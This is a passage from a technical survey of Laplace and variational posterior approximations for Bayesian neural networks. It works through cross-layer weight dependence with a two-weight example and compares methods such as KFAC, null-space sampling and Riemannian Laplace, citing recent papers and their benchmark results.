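L/(1 + 100L) with the full matrix, and L/101 with one block per layer.

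Under the full Laplace approximation, the output variance stays near 0.01 for any chain length L, because one observation with noise variance 0.01 determines the output to about that accuracy. In the layer-block version, each layer adds about 0.01 to the variance. The ratio of the layer-block variance to the full variance is (1 + 100L)/101, which grows almost exactly in proportion to L. At L = 10, the layer-block variance is 0.099 and the full variance is 0.010, so the standard deviations are about 0.31 and 0.10.

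Part of this holds for any network. Let P be the number of weights, let A be the full precision matrix with prior precision δ for every weight, and let D be A without its cross-layer blocks. For regression, the sum of the linearised predictive variances over the training inputs, divided by the noise variance, is P − δ·tr(A⁻¹) for the full matrix and P − δ·tr(D⁻¹) for the layer blocks, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Deleting the cross-layer blocks can never increase the variance of a weight, so tr(D⁻¹) is at most tr(A⁻¹), and the total predictive variance on the training data cannot fall. In the two-weight network, the totals are 0.995 for the full matrix and 1.98 for the layer blocks.

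Away from the training data, the layer-block version can instead make error bars too narrow. The full posterior gives the difference w1 − w2 a variance of 2, while the layer-block version gives it 0.02. This small network's output does not depend on that difference for any input. In a larger network, the output for an unfamiliar input can depend on combinations of weights that the training data did not constrain, and its error bars will then be far too narrow. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) shows this on a toy regression problem with a gap in the data. Laplace approximations with sparse covariance matrices missed the extra uncertainty in the gap that a posterior correlating all the weights captured.

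Tuning the prior can hide the excess variance on familiar data. The layer-block version of the two-weight network gives the correct predictive variance of 0.010 only if the prior precision used in the Laplace approximation rises from 1 to 100. This caps the variance at 0.01 in every direction, including those the data contain no information about. Practitioners often choose the prior precision after training by its score on validation data, so a layer-block posterior may look well calibrated on that data but be overconfident elsewhere.

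### Fixing most of the network

Last-layer Laplace treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and fixes the other layers at their trained values. With 512 features and 10 classes, the final layer has 5,120 weights and their covariance matrix has about 26 million entries, which is manageable even without KFAC. The approximation has no links between layers to keep, because the fixed layers have no variance.

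Fixing the lower layers does less harm on the training data than treating them as uncertain but independent. In the two-weight network, w1 stays at 0.995 and w2 has variance 0.01, so the predictive variance is 0.0099, almost the full value. It is still about 1/101 for a chain of any length. However, the last-layer version includes no uncertainty about the features, so if the trained lower layers map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, both get identical error bars.

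A subnetwork posterior allows S chosen weights, from any layers, to vary and stores their full S × S covariance, so it keeps the links between layers among those weights. Ideally these would be the weights with the largest posterior variance, but finding them requires the covariance matrix of all the weights, which the method is meant to avoid computing. A common rule therefore ranks the weights by their variance under the diagonal approximation, 1/(G_ii + δ). This variance is largest for weights with G_ii = 0, which have no effect on any training output, such as those feeding a ReLU unit that is never active.

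Faller and Martin (2026) tested this rule as a baseline in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*. The selected weights gave zero predictive variance on all their regression datasets, at every subnetwork size they tried. On one dataset, 93% of the network's weights had almost no gradient.

### Keeping directions instead of weights

The eigenvectors of the full GGN generally mix weights from every layer, so an approximation built from k of them can retain cross-layer dependence while storing only about P·k numbers. The treatment of the remaining directions matters a great deal. One option is to leave them at their prior variance:

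Σ ≈ (1/δ) [ I − Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + δ) · v_i v_iᵀ ],

where λ_i and v_i are the k largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. For the two-weight network, k = 1 reproduces the full posterior exactly, because one observation gives the GGN only one nonzero eigenvalue.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, instead keep only the directions with the highest curvature, where the posterior is narrowest, and fix the rest at their trained values. In the two-weight network, the only such direction raises or lowers both weights together, so the correlation between the layers becomes +1 when it should be −0.99. The predictive variance at the data point is still correct. An approximation can therefore have a nonzero cross-layer covariance without following the ridge.

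Faller and Martin choose directions by their effect on predictions. They take the predictive covariance matrix for a set of inputs, JΨJᵀ, where Ψ is the full posterior covariance, and find its s leading eigenvectors, U_s. They prove that the subspace spanned by ΨJᵀU_s gives the closest possible match to the full predictive covariance in s dimensions. Since Ψ is unavailable for large networks, their practical version uses KFAC or a diagonal matrix to pick the directions. It then computes the s × s precision matrix within the subspace from the full GGN, batch by batch. KFAC therefore affects only the choice of directions, and the precision matrix includes the curvature between layers that KFAC omits.

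They also prove that the total predictive variance from a subspace never exceeds that of the full posterior, so fixing weights or directions can only narrow the error bars. Deleting cross-layer blocks instead widens them overall on the training data.

### Using the full matrix without storing it

Many calculations need only the product of the GGN with a vector v. Automatic differentiation computes Jv, the change in the outputs when the weights move along v, with roughly as much computation as a forward pass. Multiplying the result by Λ and then by Jᵀ takes one backward pass. Summing over the data gives Gv, which includes the contribution of every cross-layer block, and memory use grows only in proportion to P. The library *laplax* (2025) provides these products. It can also build the dense matrix by multiplying the GGN by each column of the identity matrix, but this takes P products and is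 practical only for small networks.

For larger ones, the Lanczos algorithm finds the leading eigenvectors from repeated products. Iterative solvers can also draw samples from the full posterior. In regression, one draws a weight vector w₀ from the prior and random noise ε_n for each training example, and then minimises

Σ_n ‖J(x_n)w − ε_n‖²/σ² + δ‖w − w₀‖².

The minimising w has exactly the covariance Σ, so adding it to the MAP estimate gives a sample from the full GGN posterior. Miani and colleagues describe a 2023 method of this kind by Antorán and colleagues. The main obstacle is that the largest eigenvalue of the GGN can easily exceed the smallest by a factor of a million, which slows iterative methods and magnifies rounding errors.

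Miani and colleagues avoid this with a simpler posterior. It keeps the prior variance in the null space of the GGN, which contains the weight directions that don't change the linearised network's output on any training example, and has zero variance in directions orthogonal to that space. The covariance is 1/δ times a projection matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 0 or 1, so none are badly scaled. To draw a sample, they take a random vector from the prior and remove the part that would change a training output.

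Projecting the vector onto the null space of all the data in one step would mean inverting a matrix with NC rows, for N examples and C outputs. The researchers instead use John von Neumann's result on alternating projections. They project the vector onto the null space of one batch, then onto that of the next, and cycle through the batches until the vector lies close to the null space of all of them. Each projection requires inverting only a small matrix. A sample that takes t cycles takes about as much computation as t epochs of training.

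This posterior keeps the dependence between all the layers. By construction, its linearised predictions on the training data have zero variance and equal the trained network's predictions. This suits data with little noise, such as clean images, but Miani and colleagues say that its use on noisy data is unresolved. The largest eigenvalue of the difference between its covariance and the full covariance is at most 1/(τ + δ), where τ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the GGN. In the two-weight network, it equals this bound, which is 1/199.

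| Posterior for the two-weight network | Variance of w1 and w2 | Correlation | Linearised predictive variance at x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full GGN | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.99 | 0.010 |
| Diagonal, KFAC or layer blocks | 0.01, 0.01 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Last layer | 0, 0.01 | none | 0.010 |
| Highest-curvature direction only | 0.0025, 0.0025 | +1 | 0.010 |
| Null space | 0.50, 0.50 | −1 | 0 |

The next table compares the versions for a network with P weights, where a layer has m inputs and n outputs. For the null-space method, b is the batch size.

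| Version | Numbers stored | Correlation within a layer | Correlation between layers | Can be added to a trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full GGN | P² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonal | P | No | No | Yes |
| KFAC | m² + n² per layer | Yes, in factored form | No | Yes, with code for each layer type |
| Last layer | (mn)² for that layer | Last layer only | No | Yes |
| Subnetwork | S² | Among the chosen weights | Among the chosen weights | Yes |
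| Low-rank or subspace | About P·k | In the kept directions | In the kept directions | Yes |
| Null space | About P + N·b·C² | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling with an iterative solver | A few vectors of length P | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Recent comparisons

To isolate the value of the cross-layer blocks, an experiment should delete them and change nothing else. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (Saiapin and Batselier, 2026) comes close to this, though its model is not a neural network. The model's weights form several arrays, called cores, and its output is a sum of products with one factor from each core. It therefore resembles a sum of several chains of weights, with cores in place of layers. The paper compares the full GGN, a version with one block per core, and a posterior over the last core alone on nine regression datasets.

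The full and block versions can be compared fairly on six of the nine datasets, where their prediction errors were almost identical. On these six, the full matrix improved the test loss by between 0 and 0.03, which is within the variation between runs. This is much less than the calculation for chains might suggest. One likely reason is that the noise variance, which both versions add to the prediction, was large on most of these datasets. Saiapin and Batselier also discarded eigenvalues below a threshold chosen by cross-validation, which removes the directions in which the full posterior is widest.

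The last-core version had the lowest loss on eight of the nine datasets, but some of that advantage does not come directly from the covariance. On a dataset of building energy use, its root-mean-square error was 0.05, compared with 0.44 for the other two versions. A covariance matrix cannot change the mean of a linearised prediction, so the fitted models must have differed, probably because the covariance affects the noise and prior estimates used in training.

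In neural networks, the clearest gap is between diagonal posteriors and those that correlate weights across the whole network. Miani and colleagues trained a network of 4 million weights on photographs of faces, leaving out three groups of images, and tested whether its uncertainty was higher on the missing groups. Their score was the probability that a random image from the missing groups gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance.

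| Posterior | Bald | Eyeglasses | Moustache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal Laplace | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Low-rank Laplace (Lanczos) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Null space | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The diagonal version lacks correlation both within and between layers, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. It does suggest that the choice between the two fully correlated versions matters little for this task. On Fashion-MNIST, the diagonal posterior also reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 85.5%, while the last-layer and null-space posteriors left it practically unchanged. The last-layer version was worse than the null-space version at recognising unfamiliar images on all ten dataset pairs tested.

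Faller and Martin found that, on problems small enough to compute both, their optimal subspace could closely match the full posterior's predictions with less than 1% of the dimensions. This suggests that few combinations of weights matter for prediction, though each may involve very many weights. On CIFAR-10, their practical version, which used KFAC to choose 450 directions, had a test loss of 0.259, compared with 0.282 to 0.289 for subnetworks of 450 weights and 0.289 for the trained network alone. On ten ImageNet classes, however, going from 50 to 100 directions raised the loss from 0.270 to 0.277, no better than the trained network. The regression datasets showed no meaningful difference between methods.

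Edeling and Coveney needed many more directions in some cases. They fitted a network of about a million weights to roughly 930 measurements of concrete strength, and added high-curvature directions until the 90% intervals covered 90% of the held-out data. With the standard posterior, the intervals from 50 directions covered only about 60%. When they divided the weight of the data by the number of training examples, which widens the posterior considerably, three directions were enough. Their intervals seem to describe the spread of the network's output without the measurement noise. If so, a posterior that narrows as data accumulate should give low coverage anyway, so the low coverage is weak evidence about how many directions a faithful approximation needs.

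### Large models and low-rank adapters

Laplace approximations for large networks still usually omit cross-layer terms. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) applies KFAC to the last layer only and computes curvature from the full training set because small-batch estimates are biased. Li and colleagues developed a method that predicts in a single pass, without sampling, for networks including a vision transformer and GPT-2. They focus on diagonal and KFAC covariances because the full matrix is usually infeasible.

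Their prediction method also assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of that layer's weights. Because the activations carry uncertainty from the layers below, this assumption would discard cross-layer dependence even if the posterior contained it. In the attention layers, they fix the matrices that determine how much each token draws on the others and treat only the matrix that determines what information passes between tokens as random.

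Researchers have sampled from fully correlated posteriors over tens of millions of weights. For a vision transformer trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Miani and colleagues replaced the 1,000 output derivatives per example with one gradient of the loss. The samples preserve the loss on each training example to first order, but not necessarily each output. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 71.6%, and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.136 to 0.107.

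Large language models have billions of weights, but fine-tuning often trains only a small number of new ones. A low-rank adapter keeps a trained d × d matrix W₀ fixed and adds a learned correction BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. In 2024, Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to such adapters using a compressed form of KFAC. Compression is necessary because A has 4,096 inputs, so its activation factor alone has 16.8 million entries, 256 times the number of weights in the adapter.

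An adapter is a matrix version of the two-weight network. Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible r × r matrix M, leaves the product BA unchanged. KFAC puts A and B in separate blocks, so it drops the link between A and B inside every adapter as well as the links between adapters.

The error from omitting the link between A and B depends on how balanced the two matrices are in size. Training usually starts with B at zero, and B may stay much smaller than A. In the two-weight network, omitting the link raises the predictive variance from 0.010 to 0.015 at the unbalanced setting w1 = 10 and w2 = 0.1, and to 0.020 at the balanced point. Low-rank and null-space posteriors need only products with the Jacobian, so they could be applied to adapters unchanged and would keep the link between A and B.

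## Where the Laplace approximation fails

A Laplace approximation can predict badly even if its Gaussian keeps every cross-layer block. The Gaussian's covariance is computed from the curvature of the log posterior at the point where training stopped. In a neural network, that curvature changes away from the point, the usual formulas fail in some directions, and training often stops away from the posterior's peak.

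### Curved ridges

In the two-weight network, the observed output at x = 1 is 1. When samples from the full GGN posterior go through the original network, their mean prediction there is 0.49. Deleting the cross-layer entry raises the mean to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so ignoring dependence between the layers gives much better predictions in this case.

The cause is visible in the formula for the average of a product:

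E[w1·w2] = E[w1]·E[w2] + Cov(w1, w2)

Both versions have weight means of 0.995, so the first term is 0.99. The covariance is −0.50 with the cross-layer entry and zero without it.

The true posterior also has a negative covariance, about −0.20 within one ridge, yet its mean prediction is 0.99. The ridge curves away from the origin on both sides of its peak, which raises the mean of each weight to about 1.09, and the larger means offset the covariance. A Gaussian centred on the peak cannot offset its covariance this way, because its means stay at the peak. About 46% of the networks sampled from the GGN posterior miss the data point by more than three noise standard deviations, and 16% predict a negative output. Without the cross-layer entry, only about 3% miss by more than three standard deviations.

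The same effect appears in larger ReLU networks. To second order, averaging the output over a Gaussian on the weights shifts it by ½ tr(HΣ), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and Σ is the Gaussian's covariance. The second derivatives with respect to weights in the same layer are zero, so only the covariances between layers contribute to the shift.

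Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, attribute the underfitting of sampled Laplace to the null space of the GGN. Every sample is the MAP estimate plus one part inside the null space and one part orthogonal to it. The null-space part has the full prior variance, and it changes the original network's outputs on the training data because the weights that preserve those outputs form a curved surface that touches the null space only at the MAP estimate. When the researchers added training data without changing the network's size, the null space shrank and the underfitting became milder.

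They compared three ways of predicting on image classification, including their own method, Laplace diffusion. The networks had 44,000 weights for the first two datasets and 270,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Test accuracy | Sampled Laplace | Linearised Laplace | Laplace diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST digits | 14.6% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.8% | 86.2% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.3% | 90.5% |

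Guessing would score about 10%. Sampled Laplace did better on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to use a large prior precision there to get usable samples. A large precision keeps the samples close to the trained network but removes almost all of the uncertainty. An easy test for this failure is to compare the sampled networks' accuracy with the trained network's.

Linearised prediction avoids the problem because the null-space part leaves the linearised training outputs unchanged, but the sampled weights then no longer give a working network. The weights (2, −0.01) lie on the long axis of the Gaussian and produce an output of 0.99 in the linearised model but −0.02 in the original network. Linearised Laplace is therefore unsuitable when the samples must work as networks, for example to study their hidden activations.

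### Samples that follow the ridge

Several repairs keep the original network and move the samples instead. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, treat the loss L(w) as the height of a surface above the weight space. They draw a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian, use it as the starting velocity of a particle at the MAP estimate, and let the particle travel along the surface for one unit of time. The end point is the sample. The particle follows a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface, whose position c(t) satisfies

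c″ = −∇L · (c′ᵀHc′) / (1 + ‖∇L‖²).

Here c′ is the velocity, c″ is the acceleration, and H is the Hessian at the current position. Where the loss curves upward in the direction of travel, the acceleration points downhill, so the path bends back toward low loss.

On a two-dimensional classification problem, sampled Laplace reached 59.5% accuracy, linearised Laplace 87.0% and the Riemannian version 87.6%. The Riemannian version also had a lower test loss than the other two on six small tabular datasets. For a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 MNIST digits, the test loss was 0.871 with sampled Laplace, 0.204 with linearised Laplace and 0.115 with the Riemannian version. The Riemannian version didn't need careful tuning of the prior, but each sample requires solving a differential equation, which takes more computation as the dataset and network grow.

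In *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2023), Yu, Hartmann and colleagues showed that these samples lie too close to the MAP estimate even when the true posterior is Gaussian. The particle moves along the surface at constant speed, so part of the distance it travels is upward rather than away from the MAP estimate. For a one-dimensional standard normal posterior, a draw that should land at 2 lands at about 1.53. In their tests on Gaussians of one to ten dimensions, the bias grew with dimension. They corrected it by measuring distance with the expected curvature of the log likelihood plus the prior's precision, which makes the method exact for a Gaussian posterior.

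The Laplace diffusion of Roy and colleagues is a random walk that takes many small steps, recomputing the GGN at each one and moving only in directions that change the training outputs. For networks trained on MNIST, the probability that a random Fashion-MNIST image got a higher uncertainty than a random digit was 0.91 with Laplace diffusion, 0.76 with linearised Laplace and 0.50, or chance, with sampled Laplace. In the two-weight network, though, the walk moves across the ridge but never along it. Both weights rise and fall together, so the samples miss the trade-off between the layers.

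Two methods from December 2025 move along the ridge explicitly. One, from *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025), first finds the directions of highest curvature at the MAP estimate. It then takes short steps in a random direction orthogonal to them, correcting each step with the gradient of the loss, and stores the points it visits. To draw a sample, it picks one of these points at random and adds Gaussian noise in the high-curvature directions.

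In the two-weight network, the stored points would trace the ridge. However, the method measures the width of the noise only once, at the MAP estimate, while the ridge is about 1.5 times narrower at (2, ½) than at its peak. The method also gives every stored point equal probability, although the posterior density at (2, ½) is a third of its value at the peak.

The tubular method's calibration error on CIFAR-100 averaged 0.013 over five trained networks. The error was 0.096 for the networks alone and 0.028 after temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data. On the larger ImageNet dataset, temperature scaling had both a lower test loss and a lower calibration error than the tubular method. Noise around the MAP estimate alone gave most of the improvement on CIFAR-100, so following the valley added little there, but it added more variety when David fine-tuned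 networks on small datasets.

Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, give several copies of the trained network each a fixed random direction. They repeatedly push each copy a short distance in its direction and then take a few gradient steps to lower the loss again. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the visited weights and use it to generate new ones. The method gives equal probability to every path and to every position along a path in the compressed space. The spread of the generated weights therefore depends on the step size and the number of steps as well as on the posterior.

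The method had the lowest or joint-lowest test loss on three of six tabular datasets, and the lowest on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On one of the tabular datasets, its calibration error was 27%, against 14% for ordinary Laplace. Riemannian Laplace did worse in these experiments than in those of Bergamin and colleagues, with a test loss on MNIST of 1.11 rather than 0.115, though it beat linearised Laplace on all six tabular datasets and two of three image datasets. Reichlin and colleagues attribute the worse results of Laplace methods in their experiments to differences in network size and in how the original networks were trained. Riemannian Laplace outperformed plain sampling in both papers, but the size of its advantage depends on the starting network.

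### Flat and degenerate directions

The evidence estimate can fail in a different way. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different distributions over the data and the expected curvature of the log likelihood is positive definite everywhere. A model without these properties is singular, and neural networks are singular. For a regular model with d weights and n training examples, the Laplace approximation leads to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

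log p(D) ≈ log p(D|ŵ) − (d/2) log n,

where ŵ is the weight setting with the highest likelihood. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) calls the use of this formula for deep networks "a serious mathematical error".

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives the correct form:

log p(D) = log p(D|w₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The weights w₀ bring the model closest to the true distribution. The learning coefficient λ replaces d/2, and the integer m is its multiplicity. Regular models have λ = d/2 and m = 1. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026) notes that λ is typically below d/2 in singular models, in which case BIC penalises them too heavily.

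If every observation in the two-weight network is y = 0 instead of 1, the loss is proportional to w1²·w2², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the general rule for λ. A change of variables makes the loss locally a product of powers u₁^k₁·u₂^k₂ and multiplies areas by a factor proportional to u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂. Then λ is the smaller of (h₁ + 1)/k₁ and (h₂ + 1)/k₂. The loss w1²·w2² already has this form, with k = 2 and h = 0 for both weights, so λ = 1/2 rather than the regular value of 1. Both weights give this minimum, so m = 2 and there is a log log n term.

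In this case the evidence also has an exact formula. With n observations at x = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, integrating over w2 gives

p(D) / p(D|w = 0) = E[ 1/√(1 + 100n·w1²) ],

where w1 is a standard normal variable. For large n, this is close to (log(800n) − 0.58)/√(200πn), whose logarithm falls as −½ log n + log log n. Between n = 100 and n = 10,000, the logarithm of the ratio falls from −3.15 to −5.10, a drop of 1.95. BIC would give a drop of 4.61.

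When the Laplace approximation is applied directly at the MAP estimate, the approximate posterior equals the prior however much data there is, because the MAP estimate is the origin, where every second derivative of w1²·w2² is zero. Sampled Laplace therefore gives the output at x = 1 a standard deviation of 1. Linearised Laplace gives 0, because both first derivatives of w1·w2 are also zero at the origin. The true standard deviation after one observation is about 0.08. The true posterior is a cross along the two axes, since at least one weight must be near zero, so the layers are strongly dependent even though their correlation is exactly zero.

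The formula fails at y = 0 because the two lines of best-fitting weights cross at the MAP estimate. Flatness alone does not cause the failure. When y = 1, the best-fitting weights form smooth curves and λ is also 1/2, but m = 1. The GGN with a Gaussian prior gives the right coefficient there, because only one of its eigenvalues grows with n.

Larger networks can reach such crossings when they have unneeded hidden units, because weight decay pushes the incoming and outgoing weights of those units towards zero. With 100 unneeded linear units, one input and a standard normal prior on each weight, sampled Laplace would add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the output at x = 1. KFAC would add the same noise, because the cross-layer covariances of these units are zero. This may partly explain why KFAC samples did so badly in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Immer, Korzepa and Bauer. A warning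 sign is that sampling gives a large output variance in directions where linearised prediction gives almost none.

Better estimates of the evidence are available. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) averages the negative log likelihood over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. This requires sampling, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the scalable samplers used to estimate learning coefficients have no guarantee of convergence. Their algorithm is exact but handles only two weights. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies the same theory to low-rank adapters, where an adapter of higher rank than the task requires also contains products that should be zero. All of this work corrects the evidence, but the predictions still require a separate method.

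### Dependence on the scale of the weights

The Laplace approximation can give different answers for two networks that compute the same function. The table shows three points on the ridge of the original two-weight network, where w1·w2 = 1. The second column uses a prior precision of 1. The third gives the precision that maximises the Laplace evidence with the weights held fixed, calculated with a formula Pal and Rai derived for a single ReLU unit.

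| Weights (w1, w2) | Mean prediction of sampled Laplace at x = 1 | Selected prior precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, ½) | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| (4, ¼) | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Tuning the prior precision makes the sampled predictions worse. At the tuned precision, the covariance between the weights is exactly −1 at all three points, so the mean prediction is 1 − 1 = 0. Linearised predictions hardly change in this example because a single observation determines the network's entire function.

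In larger networks, rescaling hidden units also changes the linearised predictions. Rescaling a unit changes the derivatives of the output with respect to that unit's weights, but a prior with the same precision for every weight does not change to match. Pal and Rai rescaled the hidden units of one trained Fashion-MNIST network in 20 random ways, none of which altered its outputs, and fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to each version. The selected prior precision varied by a factor of 4.1 and the log evidence by 34,700 nats. The largest difference in a predicted probability was 0.26. Refitting the approximation after such a rescaling tests for this problem directly.

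Pal and Rai's fix, from November 2026, rescales the network to a standard form before fitting. For each hidden unit, let s be the norm of its incoming weights and bias, and t the norm of its outgoing weights. The algorithm repeatedly goes through the units, rescaling each one, until s^(1−γ) = t^γ for all of them. With γ = 0 every s is 1, with γ = 1 every t is 1, and with γ = ½ the two norms are equal. Pal and Rai use the evidence to choose both γ and the prior precision. They have not proved that the procedure converges for every γ, but in their experiments it always converged within 200 passes.

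The repair removed almost all the variation between rescaled versions. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with KFAC over all layers, it also reduced the test loss from 0.877 to 0.734 and the calibration error from 0.248 to 0.130, with almost the same accuracy. It did not improve results on CIFAR-100 for residual networks with a last-layer posterior, whose weights were already nearly balanced.

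Rescaling can also change how models rank by evidence. With both networks in standard form, the evidence was higher for a CIFAR-10 network of width 64 than for one of width 128. Rescaling the narrower network strongly and the wider one slightly reversed this ranking in all 400 comparisons.

The standard form makes the answer consistent, but a Gaussian still can't follow the curve of the ridge. Part of the difficulty also arises when training stops before reaching the balanced point, which is the only point on a ridge that can be a MAP estimate when every weight has the same prior precision.

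### Trained weights that are not an optimum

Normalisation layers make the scale problem worse. They rescale activations to a standard size, so multiplying the weights before them by any k > 0 leaves the network's function unchanged. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (Antorán, Janz et al., 2022) shows that the training loss of such a network has no local minimum, because reducing k lowers the weight-decay penalty without affecting the fit, however small k already is. The scale at which training stops depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of weight decay.

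The scale of the normalised weights affects the error bars. Multiplying these weights by k divides the derivatives with respect to them by k, and a single prior precision shared by all the weights cannot compensate for this. Antorán and colleagues therefore give each group of normalised weights its own precision. When these precisions are chosen separately using the evidence, multiplying a group by k divides its precision by k², which exactly cancels the effect on the predictions.

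Networks without normalisation layers also rarely reach an optimum, because practitioners stop training early or use noisy gradients. The evidence formula penalises the squared size of the weights, so if the trained weights are larger than the linearised model needs to fit the data, the formula gives a prior precision that is too low and the error bars become too wide. In one regression example, they were wider than the overall spread of the targets.

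Antorán and colleagues solve this by keeping the trained point for the linearisation and the mean prediction, but evaluating the evidence formula at the weights that minimise the linearised model's loss. They alternate between updating these weights and updating the prior precisions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer had also optimised the linearised model, but they used the result to change the predictions.

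| Network and task | Test loss using the trained weights | Test loss using the linearised optimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.017 |
| Transformer, MNIST point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.190 |

Within each row, the network's mean output is the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the uncertainty. All of these figures use one shared prior precision. Using separate precisions made little difference for most of the classifiers, but it improved the test loss of an image-reconstruction network from −1.79 to −2.24.

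Longer training does not remove the need for this correction. As training continued, the predictive distributions based on the trained weights and on the linearised optimum moved further apart, even in networks without normalisation layers. The correction is necessary if the gradient of the linearised loss is large at the trained weights.

### Several modes

A single Gaussian covers one peak of the posterior. Missing the other peaks is harmless if they are copies of that one, like the mirror-image ridge of the two-weight network, but not if they make different predictions. Retraining from other random seeds can reveal such differences, if the resulting networks fit the training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. In David's experiments, an ensemble of separately trained networks had better accuracy and test loss on CIFAR-100 than the tubular method, which stays around one solution.

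The natural extension is a mixture with one Gaussian per peak. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, give the Gaussian at minimum w_k a weight proportional to

exp(−L(w_k)) · det(H_k)^(−1/2),

where H_k is the Hessian of L at that minimum. A peak therefore counts for more if it is high or wide. Egéa and colleagues also use the mixture to propose samples, which they then reweight or accept and reject to correct the remaining error.

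In the two-weight network, the mixture gives each ridge a weight of one half. With the exact Hessian, the estimated log evidence rises from −2.60 to −1.91, close to the true value of −2.00. The overall correlation between the layers becomes +0.60, compared with +0.70 in the true posterior, because the mixture captures the two weights' shared sign. However, the mean prediction from sampling remains 0.74, because neither Gaussian can follow the curve of its ridge.

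Egéa and colleagues prove that the mixture's distance from the posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem requires a finite number of separate minima, and at each one the curvature of L/n must stay above a fixed positive value in every direction. The two-weight network violates the second condition because the curvature of L along the ridge is 2 for any n, so the curvature of L/n tends to zero. The leading term of their error bound is proportional to 1/(ρ³√n), where ρ² is the smallest curvature of L/n, so for this network the term grows in proportion to n. More data makes the ridge thinner but does not straighten it, and a mixture with one Gaussian per ridge never converges to the posterior.

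## Variational approximations that treat layers as independent, and what this costs

Unlike the Laplace approximation, variational inference accounts for how a ridge in the posterior bends. However, most variational distributions in use treat the layers as independent, so they cannot represent changes in one layer's weights that compensate for changes in another's.

### Fitting a distribution by gradient ascent

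Training maximises the ELBO, which is the expected log likelihood minus a penalty, the KL divergence of q from the prior. If q gives each weight an independent Gaussian with mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i, and the prior is standard normal, the penalty is

½ Σ_i (μ_i² + s_i² − 1 − log s_i²).

The μ_i² term is weight decay. The rest is zero at s_i = 1 and grows without limit as s_i approaches zero, which stops q from shrinking to a single network.

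The expected log likelihood has no closed form, so training uses a gradient estimated from samples. The usual method, reparameterisation, draws a standard normal number ε_i for each weight and sets w_i = μ_i + s_i ε_i. Because ε_i does not depend on μ_i or s_i, backpropagation can differentiate through the sampled weights. If g_i is the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to w_i, the gradient estimate is g_i for μ_i and g_i ε_i for s_i. Each step uses one or a few draws and a small batch of data, and scales the batch's log likelihood up to the size of the full dataset. Ritter, Kukla and colleagues, in *Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights* (2021), note that this takes about as much computation as training an ordinary network.

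The gradients can be very noisy in large networks. If each of P weights has standard deviation s, a typical draw lies about s√P from the mean. For a million weights with s = 0.01, that distance is 10. Farquhar blames this noise for some of the failures of variational inference in large networks, and proposes a distribution whose draws stay closer to the mean.

Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, derive the exact output distribution of a ReLU layer with independent random weights followed by a fixed linear layer, so sampling is unnecessary for such models. On CIFAR-100, their method's calibration error was about 35% lower than the next best method's. The formula covers only one random layer, so there is no dependence between layers to capture.

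### What each family correlates

Each family below is a product of one distribution per layer, q(w) = q(W₁)q(W₂)···q(W_L). The families differ in which weights within a layer can be correlated.

Mean-field inference treats all weights as independent. A matrix-normal posterior, which Louizos and Welling proposed in 2016, correlates the weights within a layer through two smaller matrices, U and V. A sample is W = M + U^½ E V^½, where M is the mean and the entries of E are independent standard normal numbers. Multiplying by U^½ mixes the rows and multiplying by V^½ mixes the columns, so the covariance is the Kronecker product V ⊗ U. If U and V are diagonal, which saves memory, the weights are independent again.

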